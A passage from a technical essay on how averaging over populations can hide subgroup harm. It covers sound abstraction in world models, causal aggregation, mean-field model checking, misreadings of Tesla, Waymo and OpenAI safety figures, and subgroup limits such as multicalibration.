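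f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

where each side reads from left to right. On the left, the detailed model takes a step and the modeller translates the result into abstract terms. On the right, the modeller translates first and the abstract model takes the step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right side allows for everything that can happen on the left. For the half-and-half population, the left side gives 4.2 and the right side gives the interval from 4.2 to 5, which contains it. A model with the rule R′ = R would not be sound, because it would predict exactly 5.

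The relation can assign several abstract states to one detailed state, so an abstract state can also be an upper bound. A population with a rate of 4.2 is then in the abstract states "at most 4.2", "at most 5" and so on. No group's average rate rises in the example, so a model in which "at most 5" this year leads to "at most 5" next year is sound.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 4 is for models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Soundness is useful because any predicate about abstract states that holds in every case the abstract model allows also holds for the detailed system.

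But the medium-risk population and the half-and-half population are both in the abstract state R = 5. A limit of 6 per 1,000 on every risk group holds in the medium-risk population and fails in the half-and-half one, where 50% of people face a rate of 9. Any predicate over R has the same truth value for both populations, so none can express that limit. Greater accuracy doesn't help, because the model already predicts R exactly with the straight-line rule, and R is the same for both populations.

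To verify a subgroup limit, a modeller therefore needs an abstraction that never merges a state that satisfies the limit with one that violates it. This requirement is separate from soundness, since the interval model is sound but doesn't meet it.

### Acting on an average

A world model also has to predict the effects of the system's actions, and describing an action by an aggregate can leave its effect undetermined. Suppose the AI system that allocates vaccine vaccinates another 50,000 of the region's million residents, raising coverage by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that vaccination halves a person's risk and that the newly vaccinated people are typical of where they live. The extra doses prevent 150 severe cases if they all go to the towns, where there are 6 cases per 1,000 people, but 1,000 if they all go to the villages, where there are 40 per 1,000.

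Total cholesterol has the same defect, since its effect on heart disease depends on whether LDL or HDL changes (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004). In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) describe experiments in which researchers assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered their total cholesterol. Some experiments found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. Different diets can raise different components, so the results could conflict even without a confounder.

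Adding composition to the state creates a related difficulty, because the shares must add up to 1. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, give the example of the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. Nobody can add an hour of exercise without taking it from something else, so the health effect of exercise alone is not well defined. The shares of risk groups have the same problem. Raising the low-risk share by 10 percentage points lowers the overall rate by 0.4 per 1,000 if the people come from the medium-risk group and by 0.8 if they come from the high-risk group.

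Even the direction of causation between two averages can depend on which actions are available. In another of Janzing and Garrido Mejia's examples, X₁ determines Y₁, but Y₂ determines X₂. Suppose Xᵢ is the number of tests for a disease in district i and Yᵢ is the number of recorded cases. In district 1, more testing finds more cases. In district 2, officials order more tests when recorded cases rise. Someone who can act only in district 1 will conclude that average testing influences average cases, while someone who can act only in district 2 will conclude that average cases influence average testing. Both are right about their own actions, and the direction of causation between the averages is undefined until someone specifies the actions.

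Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose starting from a list of elementary actions and defining causal relations by what those actions change. In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model already takes the system's outputs as its actions. This avoids the ambiguity as long as the modeller keeps an action such as "send 50,000 doses to the villages" and doesn't simplify it to "raise coverage by 5 points".

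### When an action on an aggregate is well defined

Rubenstein and colleagues state a condition under which a coarse causal model agrees with a detailed one. Let τ be the function that computes the aggregates from the detailed variables, and let ω translate each detailed intervention i into an intervention on the aggregates. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed i,

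**τ(distribution after i in the detailed model) = distribution after ω(i) in the coarse model**

Intervening on the details and then aggregating must give the same result as intervening directly on the aggregates. This resembles lumpability, with interventions in place of the passage of time. Two detailed interventions that look the same in the coarse model must have the same effects on its variables. Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so the coarse model can't contain actions that nobody could carry out.

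The condition only has to hold for the interventions the modeller allows. If a vaccination programme always distributed doses in proportion to population, a 5-point rise in coverage would always mean 45,000 doses for the towns and 5,000 for the villages, which would prevent 235 cases. "Raise coverage by 5 points" would then be well defined. A system that can choose where to send the doses doesn't meet the condition.

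Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, consider the condition very demanding. In their simplest case, each component of the cause has its own multiplier, and the totals have a definite causal relation only if all the multipliers are equal. In the vaccine example they are unequal, since 1,000 doses prevent 3 cases in towns and 20 in villages. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) takes a similar view of treatments in the social sciences, where many combinations of components can produce the same aggregate.

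One can construct a suitable aggregate by grouping detailed states according to their effects. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, put two detailed states in the same class if intervening to produce one would give the same probability distribution over outcomes as intervening to produce the other. This gives the coarsest partition that keeps all the causal information. They tested an algorithm for finding it on a simulation of 100 neurons responding to 10,000 images. The algorithm correctly sorted the images by whether they contained a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, and ignored a rhythm among the neurons that the images did not cause.

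The partition keeps only information about the outcome under study. If that outcome is the expected number of severe cases in the region, 10,000 doses for the villages and about 67,000 for the towns belong to the same class because each prevents 200 cases, even though they protect different people. To distinguish them, the modeller would have to count cases in the towns and villages as separate outcomes.

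Another approach groups variables into clusters without replacing them with a single number. Ferreira and Assaad (2025), in *Identifying Macro Causal Effects in a C-DMG over ADMGs*, show that Pearl's standard rules for calculating causal effects from observational data still work for interventions that set whole clusters of variables, even when the analyst knows only which clusters influence which. Li (2026), in *From Local to Cluster*, also defines an intervention on a cluster as setting all its members at once. This removes the ambiguity, because an intervention on coverage has to specify the coverage in every district, but the modeller can no longer describe the action with one figure.

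### Confounding that comes from aggregation

Past data on how two aggregates have moved together may not resolve these difficulties. Zhu and colleagues show that the same data can seem confounded or unconfounded depending on how someone changes the aggregate. In their example, two identical shops each sell two products at different prices, and the owners want to know how total sales affect revenue.

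Suppose each shop sells, on average, 50 units of a product priced at 10 and 150 units of a product priced at 2. Sales of the two products vary independently and by similar amounts. In the past, when total sales were 20 units higher than usual, the increase was on average 10 units of each product.

| How a shop sells 20 more units | Extra units at 10 | Extra units at 2 | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
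| With the mix that usually accompanies higher sales | 10 | 10 | 120 |
| By advertising only the cheaper product | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| By entering a new market with similar customers | 5 | 15 | 80 |

A regression on past sales would predict 120, but an owner who advertises the cheaper product gets only 40. No hidden factor had inflated the old relationship between sales and revenue, though the owner might suspect one. Zhu and colleagues also show the reverse, that a hidden factor can confound the detailed variables while the aggregate relationship still looks unconfounded if the total is set in a certain way.

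Their positive result concerns a "natural macro-intervention", which sets the total to some value and gives the components the same distribution they had in the past whenever the total took that value. If nothing confounds the detailed variables, past data correctly predict the effect on the other aggregate. The analyst doesn't need to know the prices, but does need to know that the detailed relation is unconfounded. The result is specific to the population that produced the data, because different customers would buy a different mix.

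For the vaccine system, the historical relationship between coverage and illness is therefore a reliable guide only if the system raises coverage in the same places where it rose in the past. A system that optimises its allocation probably won't do that, since it is designed to find a better allocation than the usual one.

### Totals can create false causal links

Aggregation can also obscure which variables influence which. Analysts often rely on conditional independence to work this out. If X affects Z only through Y, X gives no further information about Z once Y is known. Luo, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data*, ask whether such relations still hold when a laboratory pools the genetic material of many cells and measures only the total.

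A small example shows how they can break down. In each cell, let Y = X² and Z = √Y, with X positive. Someone who knows Y for a cell can calculate Z, and learning X adds nothing. Now pool two cells at a time:

| X in each cell | Total X | Total Y | Total Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 50 | 8 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

Total Y is 50 in both samples, but total Z differs, and total X predicts which value it takes. An analyst who sees only the totals could wrongly conclude that X affects Z other than through Y.

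Luo and colleagues prove that aggregation is guaranteed to preserve the form of the causal relations and their conditional independences only if the aggregate is linear and the equations are affine. Sums and means are linear, but medians are not, and an affine equation is a linear function plus a constant. The rule R′ = 0.2 + 0.8R worked for the same reason. When the researchers examined four pooled and four single-cell datasets, the estimated relationships between genes deviated from straight lines in both kinds. An epidemic model is also nonlinear, because its infection term multiplies the number of susceptible people by the number of infectious people.

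### Logics that separate people from populations

Computer scientists who study large populations have developed formal languages that separate statements about individuals from statements about totals. They use model checking, in which an algorithm checks whether a model satisfies a logical formula. A common language for a single object, such as one computer in a network, is Continuous Stochastic Logic (CSL), which can express, for instance, that the computer's probability of infection within two hours is below 50%.

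Bortolussi and Hillston (2012), in *Fluid Model Checking*, check this for one computer among thousands without modelling each of the others individually. They approximate the rest of the population with differential equations for the fraction in each state, then check a model of one individual whose transition probabilities change over time with those fractions. *Fluid Model Checking of Timed Properties* (2015) explains that the method relies on a theorem that applies as the population becomes infinitely large. In that limit, one individual's behaviour depends on the others only through their average behaviour.

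Kolesnichenko (2014), in *Model-Checking Mean-Field Models*, adds a layer for the whole population. The resulting language, MF-CSL, can place a limit on an average probability or on the fraction of individuals who meet a condition. Two of its operators correspond closely to safety predicates discussed earlier:

- **EP** averages a probability over the population. Its value is Σ w_g r_g, the overall rate R.
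- **E** gives the fraction of individuals who satisfy a CSL formula, which can itself be a limit on an individual's probability of harm.

In the vaccine region, where 90% of residents live in towns and 10% in villages, the two operators lead to opposite conclusions about whether the region meets a limit of 10 cases per 1,000.

| Requirement | MF-CSL formula | Value in the region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
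| The average risk of severe illness within a year is at most 1% | EP≤0.01(ill within a year) | 0.94% | Holds |
| Everyone's own risk is at most 1% | E≥1(P≤0.01(ill within a year)) | True of 90% of residents | Fails |

A language for individual risks is not enough if the model has already merged the individuals. Suppose the modeller records only whether each resident is well or ill, and gives every well resident the regional average risk of 0.94%. Both formulas then hold in the model, even though a tenth of the real population faces a risk of 4%. To avoid this, the modeller has to include place of residence in each individual's state.

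Kolesnichenko's example models a computer virus that spreads among three groups of computers. Each of the model's ten states records a computer's group as well as its condition. One formula requires that at most 5% of all computers be infected members of group Y. Another requires that more than 40% of all computers both belong to group X and have less than a 10% chance of going from uninfected to actively infected within three hours.

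*On-the-fly Fast Mean-Field Model-Checking* (Latella et al., 2013) presents a related method for models that advance in discrete steps, with separate labels for one object's state and for fractions of the population. All these methods assume that objects in the same state behave alike, so they depend on the modeller choosing states that capture the relevant differences.

Differential equations for the average are also least accurate for small groups, because they leave out the variation around it. In a village of 100 people who each have a 4% risk, the expected number of cases is 4, but the standard deviation is about 2, so the village could easily have 2 cases or 6. *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations* (2017) first checks a property for a random individual and then works out how many individuals are likely to satisfy it. It improves the approximation for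 finite populations by tracking both the average and the variation around it.

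## Have safety figures for AI systems been misread this way?

None of the Tesla, Waymo and OpenAI figures below is a confirmed full reversal. The closest is Tesla's early comparison of driving with and without its Autopilot system, because much of Autopilot's apparent advantage probably came from the roads where people used it. Waymo's advantage over human drivers holds in all five cities for which it publishes comparisons. OpenAI's estimates of the share of users who show signs of distress are easy to misread, because that share can fall without anyone becoming safer.

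### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates under a human driver's supervision. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025). The rates differ more than sixfold, but they cover different kinds of driving.

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimated how much road type contributed to Tesla's crash figures for July 2018 to March 2021. In that period, the crash rate with Autopilot was on average 43% lower than the rate for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. But a study of 28 cars, most of them Teslas, found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of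 manual miles.

Tesla had not published crash rates by road type, so Goodall could not standardise the figures directly. Goodall took a ratio from a large US study of volunteers' everyday driving, in which there were 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them. Assuming that this ratio held for Teslas both with and without Autopilot, Goodall recalculated both rates as if 28% of miles were driven on freeways. Autopilot's average advantage shrank from 43% to 10%.

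Autopilot came out worse in two of the eleven quarters, including the second quarter of 2019. The two middle rows below follow from Goodall's assumptions.

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Manual, with active safety features |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's published rate | 30.6 | 45.7 |
| Implied rate on freeways | 28.6 | 26.8 |
| Implied rate on other roads | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| Rate with 28% freeway miles | 49.4 | 46.3 |

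These numbers have the form of a full reversal, with Autopilot worse on both kinds of road but better overall. However, the rates by road type are estimates that depend on the ratio used. Goodall's ratio covers severe and police-reportable crashes, whereas Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deploys. For airbag crashes alone, the US study gives a ratio of 0.9, though its mileage implies only about nine such crashes. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting an application for European approval, includes 2025 data that imply a ratio of 3.5 for manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

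Tesla also revised its old reports in January 2023, merging the two categories of driving without Autopilot into one. It said it had found duplicate records and crashes in which no restraint had deployed. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, found that in eight of eleven quarters the merged rate was higher than both of the rates it replaced. A weighted average can't be higher than both its parts, so the underlying data must have changed, probably because Tesla reclassified some crashes. In another quarter, the merged rate implied that Teslas had driven 6.3 times as far without active safety features as with them, even though automatic emergency braking is on by default at the start of every drive. Goodall found no clear explanation, but suggested that Tesla might have left out some data.

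The next table compares Autopilot's crash rate in the second quarter of 2019 with the manual rate under each assumption, using the same road mix as before.

| Crash rate off freeways, relative to freeways | Tesla's original figures | Tesla's revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (airbag crashes in the US study) | 37% lower | 60% lower |
| 2.0 (Goodall's ratio) | 7% higher | 31% lower |
| 3.5 (manually driven Teslas in 2025) | 58% higher | 2% higher |

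Without crash rates by road type for those years, nobody outside Tesla can tell which cell is closest to the truth. Goodall's results are good evidence that the 43% advantage was not a fair measure of Autopilot's effect, but they don't establish a reversal.

Goodall also adjusted for age, because Tesla owners are more often middle-aged than other drivers, and middle-aged drivers crash less. This raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment matters mainly for comparisons with the average American driver, since Goodall applied the same owner ages to driving with and without Autopilot.

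### Full Self-Driving by type of road

Tesla now publishes some of the missing subgroup rates for a newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also works on city streets and still requires an attentive driver. The table shows major collisions per million miles in North America in 2025, for FSD and for manual driving in Teslas with active safety features. A collision is major if an airbag or similar restraint deploys.

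| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD rate | Manual rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63.1% | 45.7% | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 10.5% | 10.0% | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 22.1% | 33.0% | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access | 4.3% | 11.3% | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | −61% |

FSD has the lower rate on every type of road, but part of its overall advantage comes from its larger share of highway miles. If FSD were driven on the same mix of roads as manual driving, its rate would be 0.262. That is still 48% lower than the manual rate, compared with 61% before the adjustment.

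A finer partition could change the result again. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and that drivers may choose when to use FSD based on these conditions. The autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Koopman gives the example of sun glare in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. Glare reportedly makes the system switch off, leaving the human to drive the riskier miles. Tesla also attributes a collision to FSD only if the system was active within the five seconds before it, while the US road safety regulator uses 30 seconds in its reporting rules.

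The figures also show how an overall trend can hide an opposite change in a subgroup. Between 2024 and 2025, FSD's overall rate of major collisions fell by 20%, but its highway rate rose by 17%. The rise was not statistically significant, since there were only 29 highway collisions in 2024. Highways' share of FSD miles also fell, from 68% to 63%. With the 2024 road mix, the overall rate would have fallen by 26%, so the shift away from highways made FSD's progress look smaller than it was.

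In its best-known claims, Tesla instead compares its cars with the average US vehicle. On Koopman's reading of the November 2025 figures, FSD cars travelled 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the US average, but only 1.8 times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. American cars are on average more than 12 years old and often lack such features. Two US senators also wrote to the regulator that Tesla counted airbag crashes for its own cars but crashes that required a tow truck for the national average (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

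The national average does not come with measured rates by road type either. Tesla says comparable US data do not exist, so it split the national rate between highways and other roads in the proportions it found among its own manually driven cars. This assumes that road type affects other cars as it affects Teslas, and the national total can't be used to check that. These faults come from the choice of comparison and would remain even if both groups of cars had the same road mix.

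### Waymo and human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

Its researchers start from police crash reports and mileage data for the counties where the cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They raise the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. Then they divide each area into small cells and weight the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's share of miles there:

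human benchmark = Σ (Waymo's share of miles in cell g) × (human crash rate in cell g)

This is standardisation, with Waymo's own mix of driving held fixed. If Waymo drives mostly in the parts of a city where crashes are more common, comparing it with the ordinary human average would make it look less safe than it is.

| Injury-causing crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
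|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's highest rate, in Los Angeles, is less than half the lowest human benchmark, in Phoenix, so Waymo's overall rate would be lower than the human one however the miles were spread among these cities. But the overall figure of 82% hides a range from 65% to 90%.

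The range is wider across types of crash. Per mile, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end ones. Rear-end collisions therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the benchmark's. Someone who saw only these shares might wrongly conclude that Waymo's cars are more prone to rear-end collisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the crash mix of driverless vehicles with that of human drivers, acknowledges that its method gives no information about crash rates.

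Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages that can't be divided by hour. For time of day to account for the whole result, humans driving at Waymo's hours would need a crash rate below a fifth of the current benchmark.

Fortune (2026) quotes an article by David Zipper, a journalist and senior fellow at MIT, who argued that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder test. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the status quo, and that no public data exist for taxis or human ride-hailing. It also cites an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury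 claims than vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models. This suggests that the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference, although the insurer, Swiss Re, did the study with Waymo.

The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, have published separate human benchmarks for freeways and surface streets for use in later assessments. Waymo also does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison.

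Waymo misinterprets its own aggregate in one place. It states that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total mileage by more than 80%, but this doesn't follow from a crash rate per mile 82% below the human one. If people take robotaxis on trips they would not otherwise have made by car, any additional mileage adds some crashes. If every ride replaces a human-driven trip, Waymo's cars could drive about 5.6 times the distance they replaced (1/0.18) before injury crashes increased.

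### Chatbot safety by type of request

In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide.

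If the two topics had equal weight, the old model's average would be 52%, which would not show the gap of 50 percentage points between them. The new model's average would be 91.5%, with a gap of one point. A change in the mix of these two topics can't explain the improvement, because both of the new model's rates are higher than either of the old model's.

Any such average depends on how many prompts of each type the testers include. With nine suicide prompts for every psychosis prompt, the old model would have scored 72% instead of 52%. According to OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card (a document that reports a model's safety tests), OpenAI built the new mental health evaluations around cases its existing models handled badly. The error rates therefore don't represent ordinary use. A rate for one topic can also conceal differences between languages or age groups.

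### The share of users in distress

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of potential suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*. These are shares of a changing population, and they measure distress among users rather than harm that ChatGPT caused.

If the suicide figure later fell and OpenAI had kept the same detection method, the drop would mean that a smaller proportion of that week's users showed the signs. But the risk might not have fallen for any group, because the mix of users could have shifted toward people at lower risk, as in the online service example.

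The share could also fall because distressed people had stopped using ChatGPT or had become less willing to confide in it. It could rise because ChatGPT had become more helpful and more distressed people were turning to it.

A lower share would also not necessarily mean fewer people. If the service grew from 800 million weekly users to 1.2 billion while the share fell from 0.15% to 0.12%, the number of people showing signs would rise from 1.2 million to 1.44 million a week. The yearly share also can't be worked out from the weekly one alone. For a fixed set of users, a steady 0.15% per week could mean that the same 0.15% show signs every week, or that up to 7.8% do so at some point in the year.

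Such rare signs are also hard to detect accurately. If a detector had wrongly flagged 5 in every 10,000 users, correcting it would reduce the reported share from 0.15% to 0.10%, even if no user's condition had changed.

Even if OpenAI followed the same users over time with the same detector, a fall might have causes unrelated to ChatGPT. To find out whether an update had helped, OpenAI could give it to a random half of users and compare how the two halves fared, including people who stopped using the service.

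## How can a specification protect subgroups?

A specification can protect a subgroup most directly by limiting that subgroup's own rate. Other additions, such as comparing rates at a fixed composition or following the original population, prevent reversals without ensuring that harm to a badly affected minority shows up in the average. Subgroup limits need much more data than a single overall limit, and limits on every subgroup in a large class can be very hard to check.

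### Rewriting the vaccine specification

The vaccine region has 900,000 town residents with 6 severe cases per 1,000 a year, and 100,000 village residents with 40. Its overall rate of 9.4 meets the original ceiling of 10. Here are four things that might happen in the following year:

- **Nothing changes.** The rates stay at 6 and 40.
- **Villagers leave.** 60,000 villagers leave the region and 60,000 newcomers settle in the towns. The rate rises to 7 in the towns and 50 in the villages. Those who left also face a rate of 50.
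- **Villagers move to town.** 60,000 villagers move to the towns and now face the town rate. The rates stay at 6 and 40.
- **One valley suffers.** The village rate falls to 10, but that is an average of 2 for 90,000 people and 82 for 10,000 people in a remote valley.

The table shows whether six possible requirements would hold, with the figure that decides each result.

| Requirement | Nothing changes | Villagers leave | Villagers move to town | One valley suffers |
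|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate at most 10 | Holds (9.4) | Holds (8.7) | Holds (7.4) | Holds (6.4) |
| Towns and villages each at most 10 | Fails (40) | Fails (50) | Fails (40) | Holds (10) |
| Rate at the original composition at most 9.4 | Holds (9.4) | Fails (11.3) | Holds (9.4) | Holds (6.4) |
| Overall rate at most 9.4, and composition shift at most 2 points | Holds (no shift) | Fails (6 points) | Fails (6 points) | Holds (no shift) |
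| Rate among original residents at most 9.4 | Holds (9.4) | Fails (11.3) | Holds (7.4) | Holds (6.4) |
| Every settlement type and valley with at least 1% of residents at most 10 | Fails (40) | Fails (50) | Fails (40) | Fails (82) |

All but the first requirement need a world model that records where people live.

Separate ceilings for towns and villages reveal the high village rate that the overall ceiling hides. But they also allow the town rate to rise from 6 to 10, which would add 3,600 cases a year. The separate ceilings may also be impossible to meet at first, in which case the village ceiling could start higher and fall each year.

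Comparing rates at the original composition detects the reversal when villagers leave. It leaves out the gain in safety for the 60,000 people who move to town, and whether that gain should count depends on whether the system caused the move. The comparison also allows a lower rate in one group to offset a higher rate in another. Because the towns have nine times the weight, the village rate could rise to 49 if the town rate fell to 5.

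A limit on composition shift requires only each year's group shares and an upper limit on the spread of the rates. With a shift of 2 points and a spread of 34 per 1,000, the composition-shift bound guarantees that a rise of more than 0.68 per 1,000 in both groups would show up in the total, but smaller rises could stay hidden. The limit also does not separate villagers who leave from villagers who move somewhere safer. The shift has to be measured from the original composition, because 2 points a year adds up to 6 points in three years.

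Following the original residents does make that distinction, but someone has to trace the people who leave, and the newcomers get no protection. The original residents also grow older, so their rate may rise every year whatever the system does. It is therefore better to compare their rate with what it would be under a baseline policy than with their rate a year earlier.

Only the last requirement detects the problem in the valley, and only because someone thought to include valleys.

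### Limits on groups that nobody has listed

Listing every group soon becomes impractical. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are more than a billion ways to choose which ones a group's members must have.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) studied how to check so many groups in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Checks on single attributes, such as the separate limits by age and by region, can miss unfair treatment of people with a particular combination of attributes, which they call fairness gerrymandering. For example, a classifier that accepts only black men and white women can accept half of each race and half of each sex, but no black women.

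They define a class of groups by rules over recorded attributes, then require for every group g in the class that

(share of g) × |rate in g − overall rate| ≤ γ

The rate in their work is the proportion of people a classifier accepts or wrongly flags, but the same condition can apply to harm. Multiplying by a group's population share lets small groups deviate further, much as the c/w_g bound does. When nothing changes in the vaccine region, the villages' score is 0.1 × 0.0306, or about 0.0031. When one valley suffers, that valley's score is 0.01 × 0.0756, or about 0.0008. This is about a quarter of the villages' score, even though the valley's rate is twice as high.

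The class can't include every possible group. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Likewise, the residents of the vaccine region who fell ill are a group with an illness rate of 100%. A usable class therefore contains only groups that someone could identify before knowing the outcomes.

The amount of data needed grows much more slowly than the number of groups. For groups defined by d yes-or-no attributes, the amount grows roughly in proportion to d. Going from 15 attributes to 30 about doubles the data needed but multiplies the number of groups by 32,768.

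Computation is the harder problem. If a system treats a group differently, membership of that group helps to predict the system's decisions. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a group is equivalent to a known learning problem: given the class of rules that define the groups, find one that predicts slightly better than chance. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method always solves this problem, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes.

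Ordinary learning methods often protect subgroups in practice. Kearns and colleagues set up a game in which a learner proposes classifiers and an auditor identifies the group for which the fairness condition is most violated. On a dataset about crime in US communities, the game produced classifiers with roughly equal false-positive rates across all groups definable by a weighted sum of 18 attributes.

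If this kind of search finds a mistreated group, that proves a violation, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists. A formal guarantee would need either a class of groups small enough to check completely or a method that provably finds any violation.

### Predictions that are accurate in every group

The world model's predictions also have to be right for each group. A predictor is calibrated if, for instance, 4% of the people it assigns a 4% risk suffer the harm. Calibration over the whole population is a weak requirement, because a model that gives every resident of the vaccine region the average risk of 0.94% meets it.

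*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, a stronger requirement that a predictor be approximately calibrated within every sufficiently large group in a chosen class. The groups may overlap. The paper's algorithm searches for a group and a predicted value where the predictions are wrong on average, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more errors. The paper also proves that multicalibration barely reduces overall accuracy.

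Multicalibration can support a limit on harm, though it doesn't set one by itself. If the model's average prediction is within e of the true rate in every group, and no person's predicted risk exceeds c, then no group's true rate exceeds c + e.

The original algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that faster learning is possible when the class of groups has a suitable structure, but that in general the task is as hard as the learning problem behind Kearns and colleagues' audits.

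Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, reduced the data needed by methods that search the class through a standard learning routine instead of listing its groups. Earlier methods of this kind needed at least about 1/ε⁷ observations, where ε is the permitted error. The new one needs about 1/ε³, multiplied by a measure of how rich the class is, and the exponent of 3 is the best possible. For ε = 0.01, ignoring the other factors, the requirement falls from 100 trillion observations to one million.

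Rare harms need a much smaller ε. The error is an average over the whole population, so it can be ten times as large in a group with a tenth of the people. With ε = 0.01, the predicted rate for the villages could be wrong by 100 per 1,000, when their true rate is only 40 per 1,000. Keeping the error within 1 per 1,000 would require ε = 0.0001, for which the same formula gives a trillion observations. These are worst-case figures. A limit on group rates also requires less than multicalibration, because only the average prediction in each group has to be right.

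Okoroafor also proves that checking a predictor can be harder than training one. For some classes, an efficient algorithm can learn a multicalibrated predictor, but estimating the multicalibration error of someone else's predictor is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. This matters to a regulator or verifier who receives a finished model. They can instead measure a stricter quantity, the swap multicalibration error, which Okoroafor shows how to estimate efficiently when the learning routine is efficient. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary one, so a low value guarantees that the ordinary error is low too, but a high value doesn't show that the ordinary error is high.

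*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta already applies to hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. Users name the attributes that matter, such as age and country, but don't have to define groups. The method repeatedly trains decision trees to correct the previous round's predictions, and stops when predictions on held-out data no longer improve. In live tests, it significantly outperformed a standard recalibration method on 24 of 27 models. Among more than 120 other models, it improved a common measure of overall calibration for 86%. These results show that multicalibration is practical, but they measure overall performance, not accuracy for the worst-served group.

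### Searching the data for reversals

Other algorithms search a whole dataset for comparisons that reverse within subgroups. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox in Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Irish loan applications. Lenders approved 22.2% of "moving" loans and 20.0% of "house" loans overall, but moving loans did not have the higher approval rate in any of the five regions. Several regional rates look like fractions with small denominators, such as 1 in 7 and 1 in 19, so this reversal may rest on very few applications.

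Yang and colleagues' algorithm examines every subset of records defined by a combination of attribute values. It compares pairs of subsets that differ in one attribute and checks whether dividing them by another attribute reverses the result. They prove that the full search is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The search becomes impractical above about 100 attributes. On smaller problems, the algorithm ran on average 6.7 times as fast as a brute-force search, and ignoring subsets with less than 0.1% of the records halved its running time.

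Much of the gain comes from recognising redundant cases. Two descriptions may cover the same people, two attributes may divide them in the same way (such as a region's name and its code), or two outcomes may follow the same pattern. In health data on heavy drinkers with incomes of $20,000 to $25,000, 30 reversals were versions of the same one. In that reversal, diabetes was less common overall in the younger of two age groups, but more common in the younger group both among people who had difficulty walking and among those who did not. In a dataset of about a million Chicago traffic crashes, 4,893 reversals reduced to 3,980 distinct ones.

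Reversals can also arise by chance. When Yang and colleagues ignored subsets with less than 0.3% of the records, more than 70% of the remaining reversals persisted in at least 95% of trials with randomly changed outcomes. Most of these reversals therefore don't depend on a few mistaken records, but they might not reappear in a new sample.

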